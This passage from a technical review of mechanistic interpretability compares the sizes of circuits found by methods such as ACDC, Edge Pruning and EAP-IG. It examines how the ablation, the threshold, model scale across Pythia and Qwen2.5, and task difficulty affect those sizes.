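Bhaskar and colleagues then applied Edge Pruning to the instruction-tuned version of CodeLlama-13B, Meta's model for code. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)", with three to six literals and brackets nested up to three deep. They searched for one circuit using a prompt that gives the task as an instruction, and another using a few-shot prompt with three solved examples. Each search took about 35 hours on 32 GPUs.

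| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Few-shot circuit | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

The two circuits retain 0.027% and 0.038% of CodeLlama's edges. The smaller one happens to have exactly as many edges as Conmy and colleagues counted in the hand-found IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small, although CodeLlama's full graph has about 118 times as many edges as GPT-2 Small's.

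Several features of the experiment help keep the edge counts low. The answer is always "True" or "False", so guessing scores about 50%. Accuracy is also a looser standard than KL divergence. Each circuit came within three percentage points of the model's accuracy in its own setting, but gave a different answer from the model on about one expression in ten. The ablation also preserves whatever the model computes identically on the real and corrupted prompts, such as the fact that the answer should be a truth value, so the circuit needs no edges for it.

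A thousand edges is still too many to understand easily. Bhaskar and colleagues picked out two heads that seem to work together to evaluate part of an expression. The first attends from an operator to the operand before it, and the second attends from the next operand to the operator. They presented this as a hypothesis and did not explain the rest of the circuit.

### Size as a point on a curve

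Running a search with several settings produces circuits that differ in size and faithfulness. The docstring task shows how widely they can vary. In this task, a model with four layers of attention heads and no MLP blocks has to complete a Python docstring with the name of the function's next argument. Conmy and colleagues compared several circuits that ACDC found for the task with one that Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) had found by hand.

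| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Hand-found heads with all their connections | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| ACDC on KL divergence, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC on logit difference, τ = 0.067 | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Hand-found circuit with selected edges | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| ACDC on KL divergence, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |

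For the same model and behaviour, ACDC circuits range from 34 to 258 edges. The 34-edge circuit closely resembles the hand-found one, but both have negative logit differences, meaning that on average they give a wrong argument name a higher logit than the right one. So neither circuit reproduces the behaviour, though both may contain the most important connections.

The smallest circuits for GPT-2 Small show a similar loss of performance. Bhaskar and colleagues drew a greater-than circuit with 99.77% of the edges removed, leaving about 76, close to ACDC's 68. Its probability difference was 44%. In Conmy and colleagues' tests, the 262-edge version of the hand-found circuit scored 72% and the intact model scored 84%. The two studies used different prompts, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a circuit of about 70 edges loses much of the model's performance.

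Bhaskar and colleagues chose which circuits to draw partly for their small size. Denser circuits performed better but would not fit in a readable figure, and they drew none for IOI. A circuit for gendered pronouns with about 70 edges predicted the right pronoun only 55% of the time. Readers who judge circuit size from published diagrams will therefore underestimate it.

One remedy is to compare methods across a range of circuit sizes. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller et al., 2025) measures faithfulness at several sizes and scores each method by the area under the resulting curve. In its first results, attribution methods such as EAP-IG and methods that learn masks were best at locating circuits. These scores rank search methods but don't show which circuit size is right for a task.

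EAP-IG has remained a standard point of comparison. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, call it the state of the art among methods that rely on interventions. Their own method, CircuitLasso, does without interventions and predicts each component's activation from the activations of earlier components by linear regression:

minimise ‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ‖A‖₁

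X holds the activations on many prompts, and each non-zero entry of A is an edge. Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on 16 synthetic cases with known circuits and on IOI. It recovered the known circuits about as accurately as EAP-IG and much faster. Its λ setting also controls circuit size, with a larger λ giving fewer edges. Yin and colleagues note that the method optimises the graph's structure rather than the circuit's behaviour, so unlike learned masks, it does not directly optimise for faithfulness.

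### The effect of the ablation and the metric

Miller and colleagues showed that changing the ablation can greatly change a fixed circuit's score. In an automated search, the ablation also determines which edges survive. Conmy and colleagues repeated the docstring search at τ = 0.067 with zeros in place of corrupted activations. The circuit grew from 98 edges to 177 but performed much worse, with its KL divergence rising from 0.67 to 3.35.

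In two small transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC recovered the correct circuits perfectly with zero ablation but did poorly with corrupted inputs. This is probably because corrupted inputs leave information about position intact, as in Miller and colleagues' toy example.

The choice of metric also matters. When ACDC used logit difference on IOI, it never found the negative name movers, because removing them improves the score. Small circuits can also outperform the intact model, with some IOI searches reaching logit differences above 15, compared with the model's 4 or so. Conmy and colleagues prefer KL divergence mainly because it penalises any departure from the model's predictions.

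They also ran the searches on a network whose weights had been scrambled, removing its original abilities. A sound method should find no circuit there. All the methods did better on the trained network, but some, including Subnetwork Probing, an older method that learns masks over nodes, could still move the scrambled network's predictions towards the trained model's, especially with zero ablation. Some of what such a search finds may therefore come from having thousands of subgraphs to choose from.

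### Tests for unnecessary edges

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* provides a statistical test of whether a circuit is minimal, meaning that it has no unnecessary edges. The test adds a random path to the circuit, removes one edge of that path and records the change in output. Repeating this gives the range of changes expected from unnecessary edges. If removing one of the circuit's own edges has no greater effect, that edge is probably unnecessary too. The paper applied this and other tests to six published circuits. Circuits that researchers had built into a model met the tests' criteria, while circuits found in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

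A circuit can pass an edge-by-edge test and still be much larger than it needs to be. ACDC keeps an edge only if removing it at that point in the search reduces faithfulness by more than a set threshold, yet Edge Pruning found an equally faithful IOI circuit with well under half as many edges. The smaller circuit may use a different combination of edges, which a search that removes one edge at a time cannot find.

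A task may also have many different circuits of about the same size. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning from 12 random starting points on each of three tasks in GPT-2 Small. Runs on the same task produced circuits with nearly identical sizes and KL divergences but different edges. For a typical pair of circuits, 50% to 70% of the edges that appeared in at least one circuit appeared in both. Because the circuits were nearly equal in size, each shared about two thirds to four fifths of its edges with the other. A circuit that included all these alternatives would be larger than any one of them.

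### Agreement across examples and tasks

The searches described so far each return one circuit for a whole set of prompts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) first found a separate circuit for each prompt, then asked how much the circuits had in common. They studied five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They used 1,000 examples of each of six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of school science questions.

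They scored nodes with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP), a related method that changes how the gradient passes back through the model. The nodes were either whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) or single MLP neurons. Each example's circuit consisted of the highest-scoring K% of nodes, and the task's circuit consisted of the nodes that appeared in at least P% of the examples. They measured agreement as the average share of an example's circuit that the task's circuit covers:

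reuse = average of |S ∩ Cᵢ| ÷ |Cᵢ|

where S is the task's circuit and Cᵢ is the circuit for example i.

With K = 10% and P = 50%, median component reuse was 89% under EAP-IG and 78% under RelP, while median neuron reuse was about 4% under both. The important components are therefore largely the same across examples, but the important neurons inside them mostly change.

The result reversed when Li and Subramani compared circuits for different tasks. They measured the overlap of two circuits as the number of nodes in both divided by the number in at least one. For components under EAP-IG, the average overlap between tasks was 0.56. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. Under RelP the difference was 5.4 points. For neurons, the difference was 29 points under EAP-IG and 27 under RelP. Neuron circuits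 for different tasks had almost no overlap, except between the two halves of ARC. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros led to the same conclusions.

The choice of scoring method affected which components ended up in a circuit more than the choice of task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average component overlap of 0.23, less than half the overlap between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks.

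Many of the shared components probably do general work. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks. Of these, 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which attended mainly to the marker at the start of the text. It is unclear whether such components should count towards the size of an addition circuit, since the model needs them to add but studying them explains little about how it adds. Including them makes every task's circuit larger and hides differences between tasks. Li and Subramani also ablated only the components that were in one task's circuit but not in another's. For most tasks, this harmed that task no more than the others. But when they ablated the components specific to addition, addition lost 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25%.

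The sizes in this study cannot be used to rank the tasks by difficulty. Because K is a fixed percentage, each example's component circuit has 24 nodes in Gemma 2 2B, 70 in Llama 3.2 3B and 119 in Qwen3 4B, whether the model is adding two numbers or answering a science question. The size of the task's circuit then depends on P. At the neuron level, raising P from 50% to 75% made the circuit five to ten times smaller.

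The low reuse of neurons implies that a circuit covering a whole task would be very large. In Gemma 2 2B, a 10% circuit for one example has about 24,000 of the model's 239,616 neurons. With P = 50%, the task circuits average 2,242 neurons and cover 9.4% of an example's circuit. That leaves about 21,700 neurons in each example's circuit, each of which appears in fewer than 500 of the 1,000 examples. Covering all the examples therefore takes more than 21,700 × 1,000 ÷ 500 = 43,400 further neurons. The combined circuit would have at least 45,600 neurons, and the true number could be much higher. Even this minimum is 19% of the model's total and about 20 times the size of the task circuit that Li and Subramani report.

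The calculation counts every neuron within the 10% cut-off, though many of the lower-ranked ones may contribute almost nothing. The study mainly tested whether removing a circuit harms performance. It did not show that the nodes shared by half the examples could perform the task with everything else ablated, which is the usual requirement for faithfulness.

Li and Subramani repeated their tests on IOI in Gemma 2 2B, using features from sparse autoencoders, a common kind of dictionary. They found 256 features that appeared in at least half of the examples, and ablating all of them left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each example's own top 10% of features instead made the right name more than 100,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while those that pick out the name differ from example to example. If so, a feature-level circuit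 for all of IOI would have to grow with the variety of names and sentences in the dataset, while the number of attention heads in a circuit could stay almost the same.

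## The same task in models of different sizes

To test whether circuits grow with model size, researchers have to apply the same search method to the same task in models of different sizes. Most such studies use the Pythia suite. They usually find larger circuits in larger models, but the growth is uneven, and much of it is no bigger than the effect of a small change in a search setting.

### Node counts on four simple tasks

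In an early and unusually broad comparison, Tigges and colleagues studied the six Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on IOI, greater-than, gendered pronouns and subject–verb agreement (continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is"). At each of 154 training checkpoints, they scored the edges with EAP-IG and ran a binary search for the smallest circuit that kept 80% of performance. They then averaged each model's circuit node counts over the checkpoints and correlated the averages with model size.

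| Task | Correlation r | Probability of so strong a correlation by chance | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 0.90 | 1.5% | 0.33 to 0.99 |
| IOI | 0.72 | 11% | −0.22 to 0.97 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.72 | 11% | −0.22 to 0.97 |
| Gendered pronouns | 0.60 | 21% | −0.41 to 0.95 |

The last two columns are calculations that assume all six models enter each correlation, which Tigges and colleagues do not state. For six points with normally distributed scatter, the probability that two unrelated quantities show a correlation at least as strong as r, in either direction, is

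p = 1 − 1.5r + 0.5r³

Only the greater-than result passes the usual 5% significance cut-off, which requires an r of about 0.81. A correlation of 0.72 is compatible with anything from a slight decline to an almost perfect rise. All four correlations are positive, but they come from the same six models, so they are not independent. The correlation also does not measure the rate of growth, and could be the same whether the node count rose by a tenth or tenfold.

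From the smallest to the largest, the six models in the suite have 54, 156, 408, 144, 408 and 1,056 nodes (heads and MLP blocks), and these totals have a correlation of 0.90 with parameter count. If circuits always kept the same fraction of the nodes, their size would also have a correlation of 0.90 with parameter count. The correlations therefore cannot show whether circuits grow because the model has more parameters or because it has more heads.

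Pythia-70M never learns IOI, so its circuit for that task means little. But it has the lowest node count on IOI, and the 2.8-billion-parameter model has the highest, so including Pythia-70M would strengthen the correlation. Early checkpoints matter less, because the name movers appear after 2 to 8 billion training tokens and only about 14 of the 154 checkpoints come before the models can do the task.

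The search range may also have biased the results towards finding larger circuits in larger models. The search initially considered circuits ranging from one edge to 5% of the model's edges. If each head's query, key and value inputs count separately, 5% is about 180 edges in Pythia-70M and about 80,000 in the largest model. If a small model needed more than 5% of its edges, the circuit found would have been too small, unless the search went beyond its initial range.

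### The same steps with more heads

Tigges and colleagues also examined whether larger models solve IOI differently. They traced the circuit in Pythia-160M with path patching and found much the same steps as in GPT-2 Small, from induction heads through S-inhibition heads to name movers. Pythia also has copy suppression heads, the equivalent of GPT-2 Small's negative name movers. In Pythia these heads help, because both names are already likely when the heads act, and the heads mostly suppress the name that occurs more often.

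For each step, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the effect came from heads with the expected behaviour:

share = effect of ablating the identified heads ÷ effect of ablating all heads that could affect the step

In the models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the name movers and copy suppression heads together. They stayed fairly level through training even as individual heads changed roles. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at about 30 billion, with no matching drop in performance. The main difference between sizes was that only the larger models' circuits had duplicate token heads.

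Tigges and colleagues conclude that more heads perform the same roles in larger models, and that heads do not necessarily become more specialised. Node counts alone cannot establish this, since an extra node might have an old role or a new one. Other mechanisms may also contribute, because in some steps almost half of the effect could come from heads that fit none of the known roles. Still, Tigges and colleagues found no sign of a new algorithm in the larger models. A short description of the IOI algorithm would be nearly the same for every model, although the list of heads would be longer for larger ones.

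### Edge counts for copying and agreement

Bayat Makou and colleagues counted the edges in circuits that ACDC found in five Pythia models. Their copying task uses a sequence of 21 tokens: a prefix of five random words, a target word, ten distractors and the same prefix again. The model must then produce the target. They used five sets of words, four of which grouped words by how common they are in the training data, and ran the search three times on each set. They repeated the experiment with subject–verb agreement, choosing new thresholds for that task.

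| Model | Edges in the model | Copying threshold τ | Copying circuit (edges) | KL divergence, copying | Agreement circuit (edges) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1,324 | 0.00158 | 410 | 0.24 | 30 |
| Pythia-160M | 11,467 | 0.00063 | 1,410 | 0.28 | 99 |
| Pythia-410M | 80,581 | 0.00025 | 3,550 | 0.29 | 133 |
| Pythia-1B | 10,009 | 0.00158 | 910 | 0.48 | 151 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 80,581 | 0.00063 | 2,260 | 0.50 | 386 |

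The copying sizes are the average retained fractions converted to edge counts. The KL values come from the circuit that Bayat Makou and colleagues used to choose each threshold.

The agreement circuits grow with each increase in model size, about thirteenfold in total, while the number of parameters grows twentyfold. The largest copying circuit, however, is in Pythia-410M, and the one in Pythia-1B is smaller than the one in Pythia-160M.

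The thresholds could explain this irregular pattern. Bayat Makou and colleagues chose each one from a grid, looking for a good trade-off between circuit size and KL divergence. Neighbouring values on the grid differ by a factor of 2.5, enough to change circuit size two- to threefold. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B have the same number of edges, but the search in the smaller model used a threshold one step stricter and found a circuit 1.6 times as large. The difference in threshold could more than account for that gap. Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B also have similar numbers of edges, and again the smaller model had the stricter threshold and the larger circuit.

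Comparing models that share a threshold is more informative. At τ = 0.00063, the circuit in Pythia-1.4B has 1.6 times as many edges as the one in Pythia-160M. At τ = 0.00158, the circuit in Pythia-1B has 2.2 times as many as the one in Pythia-70M. In both pairs, the larger model's circuit has nearly twice the KL divergence, so it matches its model less closely despite having more edges. Matching the smaller model's KL divergence would probably take a stricter threshold and even more edges. These comparisons are the best evidence in the copying data that circuits grow with model size, although the second pair is weak because Pythia-70M gets only 30% to 67% of the copying examples right, while the other models get at least 92.9%.

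In the four larger models, circuits found with rare words were consistently larger than those found with common words. In Pythia-1.4B, the rare-word circuits had about 2,580 edges and the common-word circuits about 2,010, a difference of more than a quarter on the same task. The agreement task showed no such pattern.

The search method can also change the apparent rate of growth. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the copying searches with EAP-IG and looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least half of the model's accuracy. This circuit had 1.5 times as many edges as the ACDC circuit in Pythia-70M and five times as many in Pythia-1.4B. Between these two models, ACDC circuits grow about 5.5-fold and EAP-IG circuits about 18-fold. Tigges and colleagues used EAP-IG, so some of the growth they found may come from a search that becomes less efficient in larger models, although they studied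 different tasks and counted nodes rather than edges.

The apparent increase is even larger between Edge Pruning's IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small, which has about 400 edges, and the GPT-2 XL circuits of Bian and colleagues, which have at least 30,000. Like Edge Pruning, their method learns a weight for each edge, but it mixes in noise instead of activations from a corrupted prompt. It then keeps the edges with the highest weights, up to a maximum that the researchers set. The size of these circuits is therefore not the minimum that the task requires, so it cannot show how circuits grow between the two models.

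### Different circuits with the same function

The circuits in larger models also vary more between runs. When Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC three times on fresh samples from the same group of words, 68% to 73% of the edges appeared in all three circuits in Pythia-70M, compared with 21% to 27% in Pythia-1.4B. Even so, a circuit from one run kept 99% to 102% of its accuracy on the data from another run.

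They found the same with circuits for common and rare words. Some edges appeared only in the circuit for one group of words, which might suggest that the model has a special mechanism for those words. To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five sets and added the edges found only for one set. They then measured the gain in accuracy on that set and on the others:

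transfer efficiency = average gain on the other sets ÷ gain on the edges' own set

A specialised mechanism would give a value near zero. The observed values ranged from 81% in Pythia-70M to 97% in Pythia-1.4B, so edges that seemed specific to rare words helped with common words almost as much. In the four larger models, the edges found for at least three of the five sets recovered 99% or more of the full circuit's accuracy.

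A control experiment showed that the method can detect real specialisation. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, either copying from the prompt or using a memorised table, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. In the six models that clearly used separate components for the two rules, transfer efficiency was about −6%.

These results make the size of the copying circuit less definite in large models. The average overlap between runs (J, the fraction of two circuits' combined edges that they share) was 0.795 in Pythia-70M and 0.385 in Pythia-1.4B. Two circuits of n edges each have 2n ÷ (1 + J) distinct edges in total, so combining two runs gives about 456 edges in the smaller model and about 3,260 in the larger one. This is a sevenfold difference, compared with 5.5-fold for single circuits. A small part of the fall in J is expected because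 the larger model's circuits contain a smaller fraction of its edges. Two random sets of edges of these sizes would have an overlap of 0.18 in Pythia-70M and 0.01 in Pythia-1.4B.

### Induction circuits with few heads

Some recent work finds little or no growth. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, looked for induction heads in models ranging from a 51-million-parameter transformer to OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Xu found that removing 3 to 6 of these heads was enough to disrupt induction in every model. Circuits for induction and other simple abilities ranged from 3 to 11 heads, with no clear increase from 124 million to 1 billion active parameters.

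Xu first ranks heads by how much their outputs vary during training, then measures how much attention each head pays to the token that an induction head should attend to, relative to a baseline for other positions. A head belongs to the circuit if this ratio is at least 50. Finally, Xu ablates these heads together and compares the damage with that from ablating the same number of random heads in the same layers.

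As with the automated searches, the count depends largely on the cut-off. Pythia-1B has 3 induction heads with a cut-off ratio of 50, 6 with 30 and 11 with 10. Xu also measured attention to random positions to see what ratios arise by chance. In Pythia-160M, 18.1% of heads (about 26) had an induction ratio above the 99th percentile of this chance distribution, as did 18.5% (about 71) in Pythia-410M. By this looser standard, the number of heads with some induction behaviour grows roughly in proportion to the total number of heads. Bayat Makou and colleagues used a different criterion and counted 25 heads with the induction attention pattern in Pythia-1.4B.

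The range of model sizes is also narrower than the parameter counts suggest. Pythia-1B has 128 heads, fewer than the 144 in the 124-million-parameter model. If circuit size depends on how many heads are available, there is little reason to expect a larger circuit in Pythia-1B.

The comparison with other circuit sizes is limited because the ablation shows that the heads are necessary, but not that they could do the task with everything else ablated. The count also covers only one class of head, leaving out the previous token heads that induction heads depend on. The larger models did poorly on Xu's synthetic task, in which a random pair of tokens appears once and the model has to complete it later in the sequence. Pythia-1B was right 4% of the time, OLMo 1B 1% and OLMoE 5%. These models continue repeated text well in other settings, so the heads that matter in this test may be a small part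 of what they normally use.

Retraining the same model can change which heads it uses for a task, which weakens all of these comparisons. Xu trained the study's smallest model from six random starting points on stories that included a code to remember. All six versions learned to recall the code, but each used different heads. In one version, removing four heads cut accuracy from 96% to about 20%. The Pythia studies use only one trained model at each size, so they cannot show how much circuit size would vary if the same model were trained again.

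### How many ablations break a task

Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that the type of attention matters more than model size. The study compares Pythia with Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. In Pythia, each attention head has its own query, key and value. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key-value head. For example, each layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads but only two key-value heads.

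Venkatesh scored the heads on each task, ablated them one at a time in descending order of score, and counted how many ablations it took to reduce performance by 80%. The tasks were IOI, completing a random repeated sequence (induction), and recalling facts such as the capital of France. From a list of 493 facts, one test used all those a given model could recall, and the other used only those that every model in its family could recall.

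| Model | IOI | Induction | Facts the model knows | Facts the family knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The difference between the families is large, but the numbers measure how easily a task breaks, not how large its circuit is. A long chain of necessary steps fails when one step is removed. GPT-2 Small's IOI circuit has 26 heads, but ablating the four S-inhibition heads breaks the task, while ablating the three name movers does little because they have backups. A low count can therefore mean that the model has a bottleneck without a backup, whatever the size of the rest of the circuit.

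One ablation is also a bigger intervention in Qwen2.5, because removing a shared key-value head affects all six or seven query heads that use it. Breaking IOI therefore affects six or seven query heads in Qwen2.5 and two to five in Pythia, which reverses the comparison based on the number of ablations. For induction, six ablations in Qwen2.5-1.5B could affect as many as 36 query heads, compared with 22 in Pythia-1.4B, though fewer if several of the six belong to the same group. The factual recall results differ too much for the choice of unit to explain the difference.

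A more serious concern is that the decisive ablations for both IOI and factual recall in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B are in the first layer. Every later layer depends on the first layer's output, so damage there could disrupt almost anything the model does. Venkatesh found that ablating a random middle-layer head did no harm on IOI, but this does not rule out general damage from ablations in the first layer. A better check would be to ablate the same first-layer head and test the model on unrelated text.

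General damage may not fully explain the IOI result. After the ablation, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one, with the logit difference falling from 1.37 to −1.03. A model with no useful information left should give both names roughly equal logits. But the damaged model may simply give a higher logit to whichever name occurs more often.

Venkatesh also reports an abrupt change within the Qwen2.5 family, where factual recall moves from layer 4 in the smallest model to layer 0 in the other two. The text gives eight as the number of ablations the smallest model needs, but the results table and another sentence in the text give one. If the table is right, the location changes with scale but the number of ablations stays the same.

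The Pythia results show no consistent effect of scale. The IOI counts go from 5 to 2 to 3, and the induction counts rise only from 22 to 28 between the two models that can do the task. For factual recall in Pythia-6.9B, the count is 4 on the facts that model can recall and 93 on the easier facts that every model in the family can recall, so changing the facts has a greater effect than changing the model. The count of 135 for Pythia-160M is 94% of its heads.

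Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe as well as in attention. The factual prompts also had different formats. Isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require two models trained identically except for this feature.

### Possible causes of growth

Larger models might have larger circuits because they spread the same work over more heads. Suppose one head supplies the entire logit difference in a small model, while four heads each supply a quarter of it in a larger model. A circuit that must keep 80% of performance needs only one head in the small model but all four in the larger one, because three would supply only 75%. The larger model's circuit has four times as many heads, but a single sentence could describe what all four do. This fits the observation by Tigges and colleagues that larger models use the same steps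 but more heads to reach the same answer.

Redundancy does not always increase circuit size, since a search such as ACDC can discard backup routes. The discovered circuit then stays small while the number of possible circuits grows. The increasingly variable copying circuits could be a sign of this, but Bayat Makou and colleagues are cautious about the cause. Their results directly show that the search is unstable and that many different circuits work equally well, while the evidence that the model itself has several independent routes is weaker. Removing one copying circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of 75 cases and to at most 0.44% in the other six, so none of these models has a complete spare route. More likely, the interchangeable edges surround a set of shared edges that the task requires.

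Larger models may also have larger circuits because they handle different cases with different components, which would make the explanation longer too. So far there is little evidence of this on these tasks. One small example is the duplicate token heads that appear in IOI circuits above 160 million parameters. The transfer tests found no separate mechanisms for common and rare words, although they could not detect specialisation inside a head or at particular token positions. The tasks are also so easy that all but the smallest models do them about equally well, so a larger model has little to gain from dividing the work more finely.

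The number of available edges offers a simpler explanation. Pythia-70M averages about 25 edges for each head or MLP block and Pythia-1.4B almost 200, so the same contribution can spread over many more edges in the larger model. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the edges common to all five sets of words. In their source-level test, keeping all of a node's outgoing edges raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M and 85 points in Pythia-1.4B. A larger model can therefore need many more edges even if few extra nodes take part.

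However, the agreement circuits grew even when the number of available edges did not. Pythia-1B has slightly fewer edges than Pythia-160M, but its agreement circuit is about 1.5 times as large. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B have the same number of edges, but Pythia-1.4B's circuit is almost three times as large. A difference in thresholds could produce either gap, so this is only weak evidence that something besides the number of edges affects circuit size. The most plausible main cause so far seems to be that similar heads share work, because this would also explain why the steps of the IOI algorithm change so little between models.

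## Harder tasks compared with simpler ones

Whether harder tasks have larger circuits depends partly on what makes a task hard. A task may take more steps of reasoning, as when a Boolean expression has more levels of brackets. It may cover a wider variety of inputs, or draw on more stored knowledge, as questions about capital cities do. Another measure is the size of the smallest model that can do the task. These measures often rank tasks differently. Giving the letter of a known answer to a multiple-choice question takes little reasoning and almost no knowledge, but only the largest of the Chinchilla models could do it. Adding two whole numbers below 100 takes a person two or three steps, but the task covers 10,000 different inputs.

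Another problem with ranking tasks by the smallest capable model is that the result depends on the test. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) reports that GPT-2 Small cannot do IOI. The model preferred the right name to the wrong one on 57% of prompts, compared with 99.3% in Wang and colleagues' study, and gave the right name as its top prediction on 13%. Both studies used the same model, so the difference must come from the prompts or from how the researchers ran the tests. The smallest model capable of IOI therefore has at most 124 million parameters by Wang and colleagues' result, but about a billion by Xu's.

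### Ten tasks at the same faithfulness

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared ten tasks at a fixed faithfulness in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, each from a different family. They scored edges with EAP-IG on 500 examples of each task, then looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%, defined as

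F = (m_C − m_∅) ÷ (m − m_∅)

Here m is the intact model's score on the task, m_C is the circuit's score, and m_∅ is the model's score when given only the corrupted prompt. Five of the tasks concern the form of language, such as verb agreement or the plural of a made-up noun. The other five include IOI, greater-than, naming capitals, and answering questions about the colours of objects on a table.

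The circuits for subject–verb agreement had 0.71% of the model's edges on average, and those for coloured objects had 3.00%, over four times as many. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, which gives it 1,592,881 edges if each head's query, key and value inputs count separately. In a model of that shape, the circuits would have about 11,300 and 47,800 edges respectively.

The colour question takes more steps, because the model has to find the right object in a list and then retrieve its colour. Its prompts are also longer and more varied. Hanna and colleagues chose models of this size partly because smaller ones generally fail at some tasks of this kind. The comparison therefore varies at least three kinds of difficulty at once.

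The corrupted prompts may also explain part of the gap. The corrupted prompt for agreement changes only the subject's number, from "keys" to "key". The one for the colour question changes both the colours and the object, so the circuit has to carry more of the information itself.

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) again uses EAP-IG to compare IOI and greater-than, in a model with 32,491 edges, the same number as GPT-2 Small. At 95% faithfulness, IOI took 16,000 edges and greater-than took 8,000, which matches the order of the hand-traced circuits. But IOI took only 4,000 edges at 90% faithfulness, so the threshold affected circuit size more than the task did. In an adversarially trained version of the model, both tasks took 2,000 edges at 95%. The reported counts double at each step, so a smaller gap between the tasks might not have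 shown up.

One could instead make a single task harder. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) includes versions of IOI with filler text or a third person. EAP circuits in GPT-2, each with 5% of the edges, had a faithfulness of 0.07 on the ordinary two-person version, 0.18 with filler and −0.85 with three people. Even the two-person circuit barely works, so these scores mainly reflect EAP's known weakness on IOI, although the third person seems to make the task much harder for a circuit of that size.

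Bayat Makou and colleagues found copying circuits that were larger on average for rare words, but the differences in size between word sets were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. With three runs per set, their test could easily have missed a real difference.

### Calculating and copying

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, controlled the inputs more tightly. Two of their tasks use the same expressions, such as 2 × 12 + 3, but one asks the model to calculate the answer and the other asks it to spell the expression out in words. This keeps the variety of inputs the same while changing what the model has to do. They used EAP-IG on ten tasks in five models, including Qwen3-8B.

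For each task, they found the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 0.85 and used these circuits to measure overlap between tasks, but they did not list the circuits' sizes. They did list the faithfulness of circuits with 2.5% of the edges, which bounds the size of the smallest circuit for each task. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers of 32 heads, so 2.5% is about 50,600 edges.

| Task in Qwen3-8B | Model accuracy | Faithfulness with 2.5% of edges | Smallest circuit above 0.85 |
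|---|---|---|---|
| Three-term arithmetic in digits | 90.8% | 0.60 | probably over 2.5% |
| Three-term arithmetic in words | 77.2% | 0.57 | probably over 2.5% |
| School word problems | 36.8% | 0.99 | at most 2.5% |
| Spelling out an expression | 100% | 0.98 | at most 2.5% |
| Writing a spelled-out expression in digits | 100% | 0.99 | at most 2.5% |
| Finding the part of an expression to calculate first | 100% | 0.57 | probably over 2.5% |
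| Finding the head word of a phrase | 90.0% | 0.69 | probably over 2.5% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 100% | 1.13 | at most 2.5% |
| Gendered pronouns | 86.2% | 1.01 | at most 2.5% |
| Naming a category (roses are flowers) | 97.6% | 0.94 | at most 2.5% |

The last column says "probably" because adding edges can lower a circuit's score, so a circuit with fewer edges might have passed.

Calculating an expression appears to take a larger circuit than spelling it out. The same holds in the other four models, where circuits of this relative size scored 0.41 to 0.61 on arithmetic in digits and 0.92 to 0.98 on spelling out. This is good evidence that extra computation adds edges, but Kisako and colleagues scored only the first token of each answer. The first token of "two times twelve plus three" is "two", so the experiment compares calculation with naming the first number in the expression, which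 is close to copying.

Word problems require reading and several steps of calculation, yet a circuit with 2.5% of the edges reached a faithfulness of 0.99. However, Qwen3-8B solved only 36.8% of the problems correctly. A faithful circuit reproduces the model's behavior, including a weak or mistaken preference between two answers, so a small circuit for a hard task may only mean that the model does little of the computation the task requires.

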